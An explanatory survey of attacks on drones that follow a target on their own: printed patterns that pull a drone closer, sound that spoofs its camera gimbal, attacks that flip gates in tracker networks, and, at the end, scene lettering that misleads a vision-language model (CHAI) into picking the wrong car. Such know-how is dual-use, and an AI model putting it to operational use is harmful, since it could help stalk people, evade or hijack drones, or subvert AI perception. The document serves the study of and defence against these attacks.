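# Security vulnerabilities in drones that follow a target on their own: how they are found and what they mean for public safety and privacy

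## How a drone follows a target, and where it can be deceived

Autonomous target tracking lets a drone keep a chosen person or vehicle in view and follow it without a pilot steering. The Chinese manufacturer DJI calls its version ActiveTrack, and the American manufacturer Skydio calls its version Shadow. Consumers mainly use tracking for filming. For example, a cyclist can get a moving shot without a camera operator. On the recent DJI Mini 5 Pro, the user taps a subject on the screen or draws a box around it, then picks a mode (DroneXL, *DJI Mini 5 Pro Focus Track User Guide (POI, Spotlight and ActiveTrack)*, 2025). In Spotlight the drone only turns to keep the subject in the picture, while in ActiveTrack it flies after the subject.

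The feature has spread well beyond filming. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a study of a printed pattern that draws following drones closer, lists security surveillance, border control and law enforcement among its uses, and reports that police departments in the United States already track individuals this way. It also lists misuses, including stalking and carrying explosives to a target. Skydio offers Shadow for incident response and perimeter monitoring, though its April 2026 release notes for the X10D model still listed it as a beta feature.

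Security researchers call anyone who interferes with the drone an "attacker", whether or not that person is doing anything wrong. The attacker may be a smuggler trying to evade a border patrol, or a woman whose former partner has sent a drone after her.

### From a box on a screen to a movement in the air

Following starts when the operator marks a target. On Skydio's system, a box appears around each person or vehicle as the operator's pointer passes over it, and selecting the box starts the tracking. DJI's *class ActiveTrackOperator*, a documentation page for app developers, describes an added confirmation step. The app sends the drone a rectangle that encloses the target, and the drone hovers with its camera on the target until the user confirms the choice, then starts following. Two models, the Mavic Air 2 and the Air 2S, skip the confirmation in most modes. Some models also have a gesture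 mode, in which a person in front of the camera can accept the tracking by waving.

The system first stores a template, an image of the target that it compares with later frames. The tracker is the software that finds the target in each new frame. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Xie and colleagues describe the tracker as a function that takes the template and a new frame and returns a list of candidates, each with five numbers (cx, cy, w, h, score). The first two numbers locate the centre of a rectangle in the frame, the next two give its width and height, and the last is a confidence score for the match. The system uses the rectangle with the highest score as the bounding box, the tracker's estimate of where the target is.

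The five numbers express likeness to a stored picture. None of them is a distance or identifies a particular person. DJI's software also labels the type of target (human, car, van, bike, boat or unknown), but this label cannot distinguish one pedestrian from another.

The drone stops flying relative to the target if the confidence score falls too far. DJI's *class ActiveTrackTrackingState* separates high-confidence tracking from low-confidence tracking, and the low state means the drone may soon ask the user to confirm the target again or lose it. Someone who only wants to get rid of the drone can try to lower the score. Moving the drone is harder, because the attacker has to change the box while the score stays high.

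Next comes control. Xie and colleagues describe the method that they consider the most widely adopted. The drone turns, shifts sideways or changes height until the box sits in the centre of the frame, and it flies forward or back until the box is as large as it was at the start. The second half of that rule stands in for a measurement of distance, which a single camera does not supply directly. It rests on the geometry of a simple camera:

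p = f · s / d

Here s is the target's real height, d its distance from the camera, f the focal length of the lens, and p the target's height in the picture, in pixels. An object twice as far away looks half as tall.

Suppose the box is 200 pixels tall when tracking starts, with the person 10 metres away. When the person walks on and the gap grows to 12.5 metres, the box shrinks to 160 pixels, and the controller flies the drone forward until the box is 200 pixels tall again, which restores the 10-metre gap. Now suppose the person stands still and something causes the tracker to output a box only 100 pixels tall. A person 20 metres away would produce a box of the same height, and the controller has no other information about distance, so it flies the drone forward. If the box continues to cover only half of the person's height, the drone stops 5 metres away. Xie and colleagues prove that, in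 general, the final distance is the starting distance multiplied by the fraction to which the box has shrunk, with a correction for the size of the object that carries the false image. In what they call a distance-pulling attack, an attacker exploits this relation to make a following drone come closer than it should.

Commercial products add further rules to this basic process. According to Skydio, its Follow mode keeps the height and viewing distance from when following began, repositions the drone only above 60 feet (about 18 metres), and does not let it approach past an elevation angle of roughly 75 degrees. If those limits hold under attack, a false box could not bring the drone within arm's reach of someone on the ground, but a help page is not enough to establish whether they do. Some DJI models let the user decide whether the drone backs away from an approaching subject. With that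 setting off, the camera tilts down as the subject passes underneath, and the mission ends when the camera can tilt no further.

### The parts that following depends on

A drone that follows a target uses two control loops. The inner loop runs in the flight controller, keeps the aircraft stable and accepts navigation commands. The outer loop processes the images, tracks the target, estimates distance and plans the path. Because the inner loop carries out the outer loop's commands, a drone can fly steadily towards the wrong person even when its motors work properly.

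The camera feeds the outer loop and is the part most exposed to outsiders, since anyone in front of the drone can change what is in the picture. The best-known way to exploit this is an adversarial pattern, an image computed to make a neural network give a wrong output chosen by the attacker. Using a different type of camera changes the problem but does not remove it. Skydio says that Shadow switches between colour and thermal sensors, and acknowledges on its help page that tracking may work less well on thermal.

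A drone's camera is attached to the airframe by a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the camera steady. Both the gimbal and the drone itself rely on gyroscopes, sensors that measure rotation. When the drone tips forward to accelerate, the gyroscope in the camera housing registers the rotation and the gimbal's motors cancel it, so the picture stays level. Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's camera mount. In *Banshee*, they explain that these gyroscopes contain a tiny vibrating mass, which sound of a suitable pitch can shake as a real rotation would. The motors then compensate for a movement that never took place and turn the camera away from where it was pointing. Feeding a sensor a false signal that it registers as real is called spoofing.

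Visual following depends less on satellite positioning than some other modes do. ActiveTrack needs no GPS device on the subject. Other modes depend entirely on satellite positioning, such as Skydio's Scout, in which the drone holds a position relative to its own controller. Skydio warns that Scout relies on a strong GPS signal. A false position would matter far more in such a mode than in one that follows the target by camera.

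Obstacle sensing varies widely between products. Skydio does not let Follow run with obstacle avoidance switched off. DC Rainmaker's product test *DJI Mavic 4 Pro vs The Gauntlet* (2025) contrasts the Mavic 4 Pro, which has lidar (distance measurement by laser) and six extra cameras for avoiding obstacles, with small sports drones such as the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 Pro, which have no forward obstacle avoidance while tracking. These smaller drones fly the subject's own path and rely on it being clear. Even good sensors leave the gap that a distance-pulling attack would need. In the Mini 4 Pro manual, DJI warns that the aircraft cannot avoid moving people, animals or vehicles, and the followed subject is usually one of these.

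The last part is the radio link, which carries video to the operator and commands to the drone. It also acts as a safeguard by letting the operator intervene. The Mini 4 Pro manual tells pilots to be ready at all times to press the pause button and fly manually. This assumes that the link works and the pilot is watching the box on the screen.

### One target or many

There are two main types of tracker, and they fail in different ways. Single-object tracking follows one chosen target by its appearance, as described above. In multi-object tracking, a detector finds all the people or cars in each frame, and the software links the detections over time, largely by assuming that things keep moving as they were. Li and colleagues report that target following mostly uses single-object tracking, while aerial surveillance and obstacle avoidance use multi-object tracking.

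An attack on appearance, such as a printed pattern, most directly affects a single-object tracker, while an attack on motion most directly affects a multi-object tracker. For example, a sudden jerk of the camera can put a bystander where the software expected the target. These vulnerabilities overlap, because both kinds of tracker assume that objects shift only slightly from one frame to the next. Li and colleagues based their attack on this assumption.

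Deceiving the tracker can cause target loss, where it stops tracking anything, or a target switch, where it moves to a different object. Li and colleagues distinguish two uses of a switch. In an escape, a person under surveillance gets the drone to follow somebody else. In a takeover, a drone that was following its owner switches to an object the attacker controls.

### How much the attacker knows, and whether the drone reacts

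An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the system's inner workings, and black-box if the attacker sees only how it behaves from outside. Makers of commercial drones keep their software private, so an attack on one generally has to work by transfer, meaning that researchers design it against a model they can inspect and find that it also works on another. The terms can apply to parts of a drone as well as to the whole. For example, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the tracking software but has bought an identical gimbal and studied it beforehand.

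In an open-loop test, researchers play recorded video into a tracker and check where it places the box, but the tracker's output does not move the drone. In a closed-loop test, the drone's response changes what it sees next, so errors can compound or cancel out. For example, a pattern that shrinks the box at 12 metres, drawing the drone closer, might stop working at 8 metres, where the camera picks up more detail, and the drone would settle there. The pattern might instead work better at 8 metres, and the drone would keep approaching. Recorded video cannot show which would happen, but a flight can, as can a good simulator within the limits of its physics.

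### Entry points and results

The table sorts attacks by entry point and result. Xie and colleagues or Li and colleagues either tested each method named in a cell or listed it among earlier attacks. "Possible" means the design allows the result but neither group tested it. A dash means the entry point offers no direct route to that result.

| Entry point | Target loss | Target switch | Distance pulling | Crash | Takeover | Data exposure |
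|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera sees | Printed patches, projected light | A person walking a calculated path | Printed pattern | Follows from distance pulling | Capture with a net, after distance pulling | Possible, from a captured drone |
| The camera's motion | Sound | Sound | Possible | Possible | Drone follows the attacker's decoy | – |
| Other sensors (flight gyroscope, obstacle cameras) | Possible | Possible | – | Possible | Possible | – |
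| Satellite signals | Possible | Possible, if the drone follows a position | – | Possible | Possible | – |
| Radio and software | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The columns are not independent. Xie and colleagues treat distance pulling mainly as a way to reach other results, because it brings the drone within range of a net, a blow, or sensor attacks that work only at a few metres. Target loss is often temporary, since the operator can select the target again. A captured drone cannot resume following, and its flight logs may identify the pilot. That is a security leak if the drone belongs to a police force, but the logs may also be the only evidence available to someone being stalked.

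"Takeover" also covers more than one kind of attack. An intruder on the radio link may fly the drone directly. In a target switch, the drone's own software still flies it but follows the attacker, who steers it by walking.

### When a failure is a vulnerability

Drones that follow a target sometimes lose it or switch to another without any attack, as their manufacturers acknowledge. In the Mini 4 Pro manual, DJI warns that the drone may swap its subject for another that passes nearby. It advises extra care on snow, in very dark or very bright light, and when the subject changes shape drastically or matches the background. If something hides the subject, the drone keeps flying at its current speed and orientation for 8 seconds while it tries to find the subject again, and it exits ActiveTrack if it has not succeeded within 10 seconds. Skydio's drone tries for about 5 seconds to predict where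 a hidden subject will reappear, and Skydio says the drone may jump to a similar subject during that time. The company also advises against viewing people from directly above, where the system has more trouble recognising them.

Ordinary failures like these become vulnerabilities when someone other than the operator can cause them deliberately and reliably, using means available to an outsider. If two people in dark coats happen to cross paths and the drone starts following the wrong one, nobody has exploited anything. If one of them can make the drone switch at a chosen moment, it has a vulnerability, even though the operator's screen shows the same thing in both cases.

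Experiments therefore need to separate the effect of an attack from the tracker's ordinary errors. Li and colleagues place a decoy pedestrian close to the real target, the same situation in which DJI warns of accidental swaps. A switch can be attributed to the sound only if we know how often the tracker switches in the same scene without it. Opening an umbrella can also disrupt tracking, because it hides part of the person. Xie and colleagues observed that trackers mostly carry on normally when the subject opens a plain umbrella, so it is reasonable to attribute the effect of a patterned one to its pattern.

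Some cases fall between ordinary failure and security vulnerability. A fugitive who runs under trees defeats the tracker deliberately, but it would be odd to call the trees an exploit. The lack of forward obstacle avoidance on a sports drone is a design choice rather than a vulnerability in itself, though it can turn a tracking error into a collision. Whether an error was accidental or caused by an attacker may hardly matter to a person whom a police drone follows by mistake, because the harm is the same. It matters a great deal for the remedy, because better training data should make accidental target swaps rarer, but an attacker can study the improved tracker and try again.

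### What each kind of evidence can answer

Reasoning from the design is the easiest way to get evidence and comes first. The box-size rule alone is enough to predict that a false box could pull a drone in. But it does not show how hard it is to produce such a box, or whether a given product has another check that would catch it.

Tests of the tracking software address the first of those gaps. They run on recorded or simulated images, so researchers can test many trackers on thousands of frames and measure how often the box goes wrong. They also suit the study of defences, which should be judged by both their detection rate and their false alarm rate, meaning how often they raise an alarm when there is no attack. False alarms matter because a drone that abandons its subject every few minutes for no reason is of little use.

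Software tests assume that the false signal reaches the sensor. Experiments on single sensors physically test whether sound disturbs a gyroscope or light disturbs a camera, and from how far away. Only trials on complete drones show whether the disturbance gets through the rest of the system and changes where the drone flies. Trials on commercial products matter most to the public because people own these drones. These trials are small because each flight takes time and may destroy a drone, and a result for one model and software version may not hold after the next update. Researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

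Inspecting the firmware, the software stored on the drone itself, reveals which checks the drone runs, what it records, and who could read the recordings. Records from the field show who flies these drones and against whom, and occasionally that an attack has taken place, but they are weak evidence of causes. If a log records that a drone lost its subject at a fence line, the cause could be a printed pattern, a burst of sound, a patch of snow or a second man in a similar jacket, and without saved video there may be no way to tell which.

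## What can be worked out from the design alone

An analyst can find some weaknesses of a following drone without testing one, because published descriptions of the box-size rule, the gyroscope and the newest trackers contain enough detail. The conclusions are only as reliable as their assumptions, though, and in one case an error in the published mathematics makes the attack look stronger than it is.

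### Where the drone stops

Suppose a person of height h stands at distance d₀ when tracking begins. By the camera equation, the box is f · h / d₀ pixels tall. The person then opens an umbrella of height u, and a pattern on it leads the tracker to draw its box around only a fraction r of that height. When the drone is at distance d, the box is r · f · u / d pixels tall. The controller stops moving the drone when this equals the height at the start:

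r · f · u / d = f · h / d₀

The focal length cancels out, which leaves

d = r · (u / h) · d₀

If the drone starts 12 metres away, the umbrella is as tall as the person, and the box covers half the umbrella's height, the drone settles at 6 metres. Real umbrellas are shorter than adults, so the drone comes even closer. With a 1-metre umbrella and a person 1.7 metres tall, a box covering half the umbrella's height makes the drone settle at 3.5 metres.

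If the box always covers the same fraction of the umbrella's height, the drone stops at a fixed distance. If the umbrella is as tall as the target, the drone starts 12 metres away and the box covers half the umbrella's height, the box returns to its original height in the picture at 6 metres. The drone then hovers there for as long as the umbrella stays open. For the drone to keep approaching, the fraction must keep falling, to less than half at 6 metres, less than a quarter at 3 metres, and less than one twenty-fourth at half a metre, the distance at which Xie and colleagues count a crash.

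A half-size picture of a person cannot meet that condition, because the box covers the same figure at every distance. This fits the white-box trials, in which patterns that kept the box on one fixed area never brought the drone within half a metre, while patterns that drew the box onto smaller and smaller details brought it that close every time.

The formula gives the drone's resting point but not how it gets there. A drone that approaches at 5 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 2.5 metres to stop. If the controller starts braking only when the box reaches the right size, a predicted stop at 2 metres becomes a collision. Other factors can make the attack less effective by keeping the drone farther from the person. A drone that holds its altitude cannot come nearer than that altitude, whatever the size of the box. The formula also assumes that the camera sees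 the person square on. From 12 metres away and 5 metres up, a standing person looks about 9 per cent shorter, so the drone tries to match a smaller box and stops at 6.6 metres instead of 6.

### A ratio of lengths or a ratio of areas

In their version of the formula, Xie and colleagues define r, the "shrink rate", as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella. In the proof, however, they multiply a length by r. This gives a different answer, because a box half as tall and half as wide covers only a quarter of the area. If r is a ratio of areas and the box keeps its proportions, its height is multiplied by √r, so the formula should have √r in place of r.

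Other work on camera-based following supports using the square root of the area. *Estimation and Tracking of a Moving Target by Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) derives from the same camera model that a box's area falls with the square of the distance, provided the camera keeps a fixed angle to the target. *VG-Swarm* (2022), which describes a drone swarm, replaces a ratio of heights with the square root of a ratio of areas to estimate distance. The table shows where a drone that starts at 12 metres would settle, with an umbrella the same size as the person.

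| Shrink rate | Stopping distance, as a ratio of lengths | Stopping distance, as a ratio of areas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.8 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 | 6.0 m | 8.5 m |
| 0.25 | 3.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 0.1 | 1.2 m | 3.8 m |

Xie and colleagues write that a shrink rate of 0.5 cuts the tracking distance in half. But they define the rate as a ratio of areas, so the drone would keep 71 per cent of its distance, and halving it would take a rate of 0.25. The slip affects how to read their software score, which averages over area thresholds from 0.9 down to 0.1. A frame that passes only the 0.9 threshold would move the drone from 12 metres to 11.4. The slip doesn't affect their physical trials, where they measured the distance itself.

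The square root holds only if the box keeps its shape as it shrinks. If the shape changes, the outcome depends on what the controller keeps constant. The robot in *Human Following for Wheeled Robot with Monocular Pan-tilt Camera* (2019) keeps the box's height constant, while Xie and colleagues' test drone keeps its area constant. Suppose a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide stands 12 metres away, and the box jumps from the person to a round umbrella 1 metre across. The new box is shorter than the old one but slightly larger in area. A controller that keeps the box's height constant flies the drone in to 7.1 metres, while one that keeps the area constant backs it off to 13 metres.

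### Drones that get their distance another way

Some designs convert the size of the bounding box into a distance in metres instead of comparing sizes. In *Model Predictive Spherical Image-Based Visual Servoing On SO(3) for Aggressive Aerial Tracking* (2022), a drone flies towards a racing gate and computes the range from the gate's diameter, which it has in memory, and the longer side of the box. Knowing the diameter does not protect the estimate from an error in the box, because the computer divides by the length of that side. A box half as long doubles the estimated range.

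A minimum distance can fail for the same reason unless the drone measures it using something other than the box. The drone in *Active Face Frontalization using Commodity Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) flies towards a person but stays at least 1.5 metres away, and it estimates distance from the height of the box. If the safety limit relies on that estimate too, a box at half its proper height would let the drone get as close as 75 centimetres before the limit took effect.

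The argument does not apply to the robot in *A Cost-Effective Person-Following System for Assistive Unmanned Vehicles with Deep Learning* (2020), which reads distance from a depth camera at the centre of the bounding box. Shrinking the box does not change the measured distance as long as its centre stays on the person. To make the person seem farther away, an attacker would have to move the centre onto something more distant, such as a wall behind them.

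However, a drone that carries a depth camera does not necessarily use depth to follow its target. The racing-gate drone and the one built by Xie and colleagues both carried an Intel RealSense D435i depth camera, but both used the ordinary picture to follow their targets.

### Fast vibration that reads as slow rotation

A gyroscope's electronics sample its motion at regular intervals and record nothing in between. This can cause an effect called aliasing, which Project Rhea's *Animated Aliasing Example* illustrates with a wheel that turns once every five seconds under a flashing light. If the light flashes every five seconds, the wheel appears to stand still. If it flashes every 4.5 seconds, the wheel makes nine tenths of a turn between flashes and appears to turn backwards by a tenth.

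Vibration behaves the same way. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 samples a second of something that vibrates 1,010 times a second. The vibration completes 1.01 cycles between samples, but the full cycle brings it back to where it was, so each sample shows an advance of only one hundredth of a cycle. Over a second these advances add up to 10 cycles, and the record matches that of a vibration at 10 cycles a second.

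The match is exact. *Aliasing in a nutshell* (2022) contains the short proof. For a vibration of v cycles a second, a sampling rate of R, and any whole numbers k and n,

sin(2π(v + kR)n/R) = sin(2πvn/R + 2πkn) = sin(2πvn/R)

The extra term adds only whole turns, which don't change the value of a sine wave. Sampling at twice the vibration's frequency would avoid the problem, as a lecture from the University of Illinois explains. But drone gyroscopes sample at a rate far below the resonant frequency of the tiny mass inside them, according to Li and colleagues.

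Aliasing matters because a slower oscillation with the same peak speed swings through a wider angle. If the false signal peaks at 20 degrees per second, it would correspond to a swing of about 0.006 degrees at 1,010 cycles per second, which is too small to matter. At 10 cycles per second, the swing would be about 0.64 degrees, and slow enough for the camera mount's motors to follow.

Software that has only the samples cannot undo this, because the two vibrations produce identical samples. Any fix has to be made before sampling or use a different sensor. According to Indiana University's *Chapter Five*, a text on digital audio, when sampling rates were low people either filtered out the high frequencies beforehand or hoped that their aliases would be weak. For camera mounts, Li and colleagues suggest shielding the gyroscope from sound and improving the electronics that prepare and sample its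 signal, but they warn that this often means redesigning the mount.

Arithmetic alone predicts only a wobble. The false rotation reverses direction halfway through each cycle, which would shake the picture without turning the camera towards anyone in particular. Its direction at any moment depends on where in the vibration each sample falls, which an outsider cannot work out in advance and which shifts as the sampling clock drifts. To get a steady turn, Li and colleagues had to monitor the mount's actual movement and adjust the sound as they went. They also found that the effect depended strongly on how loud the sound was at the mount, and they describe their model of the mount's control system as simplified.

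### Trackers that skip part of their own network

Many recent trackers are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of similar layers, each of which refines the output of the one below. Running every layer on every frame strains a small drone's computer, so some researchers add gates. For each frame, a gate computes a score that determines whether the next layer runs. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, argue that these gates introduce a weakness.

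The argument compares two nearly identical inputs a distance 2e apart, one scoring just above the gate's threshold and one just below. The network runs the layer for one input and skips it for the other, so the outputs differ by some amount J, however similar the inputs are. Sensitivity, the change in output divided by the change in input, is then about J / (2e). If J is 1, the sensitivity is 50 when e is 0.01 and 5,000 when e is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as e shrinks. The function therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, which is an upper bound on sensitivity.

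The proof is correct if J is greater than zero, which Liang and colleagues assume. It does not establish how large J is, and the practical risk depends on that. J measures how much the layer changes its input. Designers add gates to skip layers that would change little, so a well-trained gate should have its threshold where J is small. Sensitivity is infinite at the threshold even if the jump is too small to move the box by one pixel.

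Any tracker that picks the highest-scoring candidate has infinite sensitivity, even without gates. When two pedestrians tie at 0.80, the slightest change to the image can move the box from one to the other. Gates add more places inside the network where such a jump can happen, and an attacker may find them easier to aim at.

The proof also does not show how many frames of ordinary video score close to the threshold. If a frame scores 0.9 against a threshold of 0.5, no tiny change will flip the gate. Random noise lowered one tracker's precision by only about one to six points on the six sets of video Liang and colleagues used, which suggests that chance rarely pushes frames across the threshold with serious results. Even under changes computed to flip the gates, the early gates seldom flipped, though most of the later ones did. Liang and colleagues explain that the disturbance grows as it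 passes through the layers, which is plausible, but their proof covers only a single gate at its threshold, not this growth.

It is also unclear whether a physical object could do this. Liang and colleagues altered the pixels digitally, making a new alteration to each frame after the camera captured it and before the tracker processed it. A person standing in front of a drone cannot access the frames at that stage. A printed object fills only part of the picture, and one print has to work at changing distances and angles. Xie and colleagues steered the box with a printed umbrella, but they designed it to change the box directly, so their result does not answer the question about gates.

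Liang and colleagues mention softening the threshold as a possible defence. The network could blend the two outputs over a range of scores, so that the result changes gradually instead of jumping. But it would have to run the layer for every frame that scored in that range, and so would lose part of the saving that justified the gate.

### From a published design to a drone on sale

An outsider often cannot tell whether a product matches the design an analysis assumes. A buyer of a DJI or Skydio drone does not know whether the controller keeps the height or the area of the target's bounding box constant, or what filter precedes the gyroscope's sampler. The trackers that Liang and colleagues attacked are research models, and companies need not reveal whether their drones use anything similar.

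Flight tests do not always reveal what a product's design leaves unclear. After testing commercial drones, Xie and colleagues could only suspect that the two smallest lacked a check on the tracking state that a more advanced model has. They left a fuller understanding of commercial systems to future work.

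## Tests of the tracking software alone

For an open-loop test, someone marks the target's true position in every frame of a recorded video. Researchers then run the tracker on the video and on an altered copy, and count how much more often the tracker's box misses the target on the copy. Most of these studies report two scores, precision and success. Precision is the percentage of frames in which the centre of the box is close to the target's true centre, usually within 20 pixels. Success measures how well the box overlaps the target's true outline, on a scale from 0 to 100.

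### Attacks from 2019 to 2022

Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, computed poster images meant to draw a tracker's box away from a person walking past. They attacked GOTURN, a neural network that searches only the area around the target's last position, so the image had to work even when only a small part of it was in view. They computed the images entirely in a simulator, using their knowledge of the network's inner workings. They then displayed the images on a 50-inch television in view of a Parrot Bebop 2 drone's camera. With the drone stationary, the tracker locked onto the screen in 57 of 80 runs.

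In 18 more runs, Wiyatno and Xu let the tracker steer the drone, and the tracker locked onto the screen in 6. The drop from 71 to 33 per cent is hard to attribute to chance, even with so few flights. They noticed that the drone's momentum often carried the camera along until the tracker found the person again, and they also blamed blur and reflections. The conditions favoured the attack because the researchers had corrected the camera's picture for the lighting in the room.

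*Cooling-Shrinking Attack* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) altered the video itself rather than using a physical object. It mainly attacked SiamRPN++, a Siamese tracker, which passes the template and each new frame through the same network and compares the results. The alterations lowered the tracker's score at the target's position and shrank the box. On OTB100, a benchmark of 100 videos, altering every frame lowered precision from 91.4 to 49.1, and altering only the template at the start lowered it to 71.3. Visible random noise lowered precision almost as far, to 54.2, so the main advantage of the computed alterations was that they were harder to see. Under the box-size rule, a shrinking box would also make a following drone move closer, but Yan and colleagues used the shrinking only to make the tracker lose its target.

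On LaSOT, a larger set of videos, the attack lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ by 32 points and those of three other trackers by only 6 or 7. The paper nevertheless describes the attack as transferring well to those three.

A black-box attack, which needs no knowledge of the network, followed a year later. Jia, Song and colleagues (2021), in *IoU Attack*, tried slight variations of noise on each frame, kept the one that moved the box furthest from its normal position, and repeated the process. On the VOT2019 benchmark, which counts how often a tracker loses its target completely, the attack raised SiamRPN++'s failures from 94 to 314, compared with 145 under plain random noise. Failures also rose for two trackers of different designs, from 55 to 127 for DiMP and from 182 to 293 for LTMU. While SiamRPN++ was still on its target, its boxes were almost as accurate as before, so the harm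 came from losing the target more often. The attacker still has to see the box that the tracker produces for every trial version of every frame, and somebody standing under a drone can't see those boxes.

In *Ad2Attack*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2022) attacked trackers built for drones by altering the image at the step where the tracker resizes the part of the frame it is about to search. They report a large loss of performance in the most advanced Siamese trackers. When Liang and colleagues ran the attack on a newer tracker in 2026, it had much less effect, lowering precision from 84.3 to 71.9 on one set of drone videos.

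AttrackZone, also from 2022, returned to attacks in the physical scene. It uses a projector to cast light that moves a Siamese tracker's box onto another object. *ControlLoc* (2024), a study of attacks on the cameras of driverless cars, classes AttrackZone as a white-box attack. The projector requires no access to the drone, but its light is harder to see in daylight. This may be one reason the attack in *ControlLoc* instead uses a patch designed to work under different lighting.

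Multi-object trackers have to be attacked differently, because they keep a track alive for some frames after the object disappears, so an attacker who only hides the object has to hide it for longer than that. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019) describes a quicker method, in which the attacker makes the detector briefly place the object's box slightly to one side. The software treats this as real movement and moves the track in that direction, so when the true box returns, it no longer matches the track. In 20 video clips, two or three consecutive frames with a false box were enough on average. The research concerned driverless cars, but surveillance drones that follow many objects link their detections in a similar way.

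### The Path-Inversion attack

In the most extensive test on drone video, from August 2026, Liang and colleagues attacked AVTrack, SGLATrack and LGTrack, three research trackers with layer-skipping gates. For each tracker, they trained a second network to alter video frames, changing no pixel by more than 2.5 per cent of its full range. The training rewarded alterations for pushing each gate towards the opposite of its normal decision and for flattening the tracker's scores so that no position stood out.

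The attack was trained on general videos and tested on six benchmarks of drone footage, one of which repeats another at a lower frame rate. The table gives precision before and after the attack.

| Benchmark | Videos | AVTrack | SGLATrack | LGTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTB70 | 70 | 84.3 → 16.1 | 84.4 → 11.1 | 84.0 → 47.7 |
| UAV123 | 123 | 84.8 → 11.6 | 84.9 → 17.7 | 83.9 → 48.2 |
| UAV123 at 10 frames per second | 123 | 83.2 → 16.1 | 82.6 → 21.2 | 82.6 → 49.8 |
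| UAVDT | 50 | 82.1 → 18.2 | 81.9 → 15.3 | 80.5 → 32.5 |
| VisDrone2018 | 35 | 86.0 → 16.4 | 81.2 → 19.9 | 87.1 → 44.0 |
| UAVTrack112 | 112 | 80.3 → 16.8 | 82.8 → 22.8 | 80.7 → 41.9 |

The trackers also failed sooner under attack. On DTB70, the overlap between AVTrack's box and the target first fell below half after about 25 frames under attack, compared with about 176 normally. At 30 frames a second, that is less than one second instead of nearly six.

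LGTrack held up better, according to Liang and colleagues, because it has gates on only three layers, about 30 per cent as many as AVTrack, and because it was a stronger tracker to begin with. The table does not support the second reason, since all three trackers start at an average of about 83.

For comparison, the researchers retrained earlier attacks against AVTrack and ran them on the same videos. One of them, RTAA, recalculates its alteration for every frame while the tracker runs, which makes it powerful but slow. Another, ICAttack (2026), belongs to a recent group of attacks on trackers that combine colour and thermal video. In the next table, the averages over the six benchmarks are simple means of the published scores, and the speed is AVTrack's with the attack running.

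| Attack on AVTrack | Precision on DTB70 | Average precision, six benchmarks | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| Random noise | 82.3 | 80.9 | – |
| Ad² Attack | 71.9 | 73.9 | 49.7 |
| Cooling-Shrinking | 71.2 | 69.8 | 17.0 |
| ICAttack | 38.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 |
| RTAA | 19.0 | 26.7 | 4.6 |
| Path-Inversion | 16.1 | 15.9 | 62.5 |

Path-Inversion did the most damage, even though it was allowed a smaller change to each pixel than most of the other attacks. On DTB70, RTAA came within three points of it without targeting the gates, so a strong attack on this tracker was possible without them. Targeting the gates gave a somewhat stronger attack that ran more than thirteen times as fast.

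Interfering with AVTrack's gates does not necessarily ruin its tracking. Liang and colleagues adapted SlowFormer, an attack that makes networks of this kind waste computing time, and it lowered AVTrack's precision on UAV123 from 84.8 to 82.7. Random noise lowered it to the same figure.

They then measured the effect of running the wrong layers separately from the effect of the altered picture, which is possible only in software. They recorded which layers AVTrack ran on the altered video and forced it to run the same layers on the clean video, then did the reverse. On DTB70, the success score was 65.0 normally and 8.2 under attack. It was 50.4 with altered pictures and the normal layers, and 37.0 with clean pictures and the wrong layers.

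Over all six benchmarks, restoring the normal layers won back 81.5 per cent of the loss. The altered pictures alone account for the other 18.5 per cent and the wrong layers alone for 40.8 per cent, so about 41 per cent appears only when the two occur together. These results don't fully support the conclusion of Liang and colleagues that the overwhelming majority of the damage comes from the layers. The proof about gates left open how much a wrong decision matters. The experiment shows that it matters a good deal when many gates flip at once, as six or more did in over 90 per cent of frames under this attack, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a single flip.

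The size of the gates' contribution is also uncertain because two sets of runs conflict. In one, leaving out the part of the training that targets the gates weakened the attack, raising the tracker's precision on DTB70 from 16.1 to 52.7. In the other, keeping that part but giving it little weight left precision at 84.8, which amounts to no attack. It is hard to see why giving that part little weight should weaken the attack so much more than leaving it out.

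The transfer results matter most for judging the risk to drones on sale. An attack trained on one of the three trackers did less harm to the other two, and the size of the drop varied from pair to pair. Liang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the trackers' gates. An attacker who does not know which tracker a drone uses could not count on the results in the first table.

### Signs that a drone can read

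Some newer drone software picks its target from a description in ordinary language. An operator might ask one such system, CloudTrack, to "find a red Ford Mustang". A detector first picks out all the cars in view. A vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both pictures and text, then judges which car fits the description. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed that text in the scene can mislead this second step.

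Burbano and colleagues tested CloudTrack on the task of finding a Santa Cruz Police Department patrol car. The attack was to put lettering on an ordinary car, and it succeeded if the model identified that car as the police car. The pictures came from a driving simulator, seen from varied heights and angles, and the researchers added the lettering digitally. They used a second language model to suggest wordings and an automatic search to choose the wording and colours. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the model picked the wrong car.

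| Condition | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lettering | 0 | 14.5 |
| SceneTAP, an earlier method | 77.0 | 42.5 |
| CHAI, on the pictures used to design it | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| CHAI, on new pictures | 91.0 | 66.5 |
| CHAI, on new pictures with simulated rain | 80.1 | 76.5 |

The introduction to *CHAI* gives a top figure of 95.5 per cent for CloudTrack, but the highest in the paper's results is 92.5 per cent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be easier or harder to mislead in this way.

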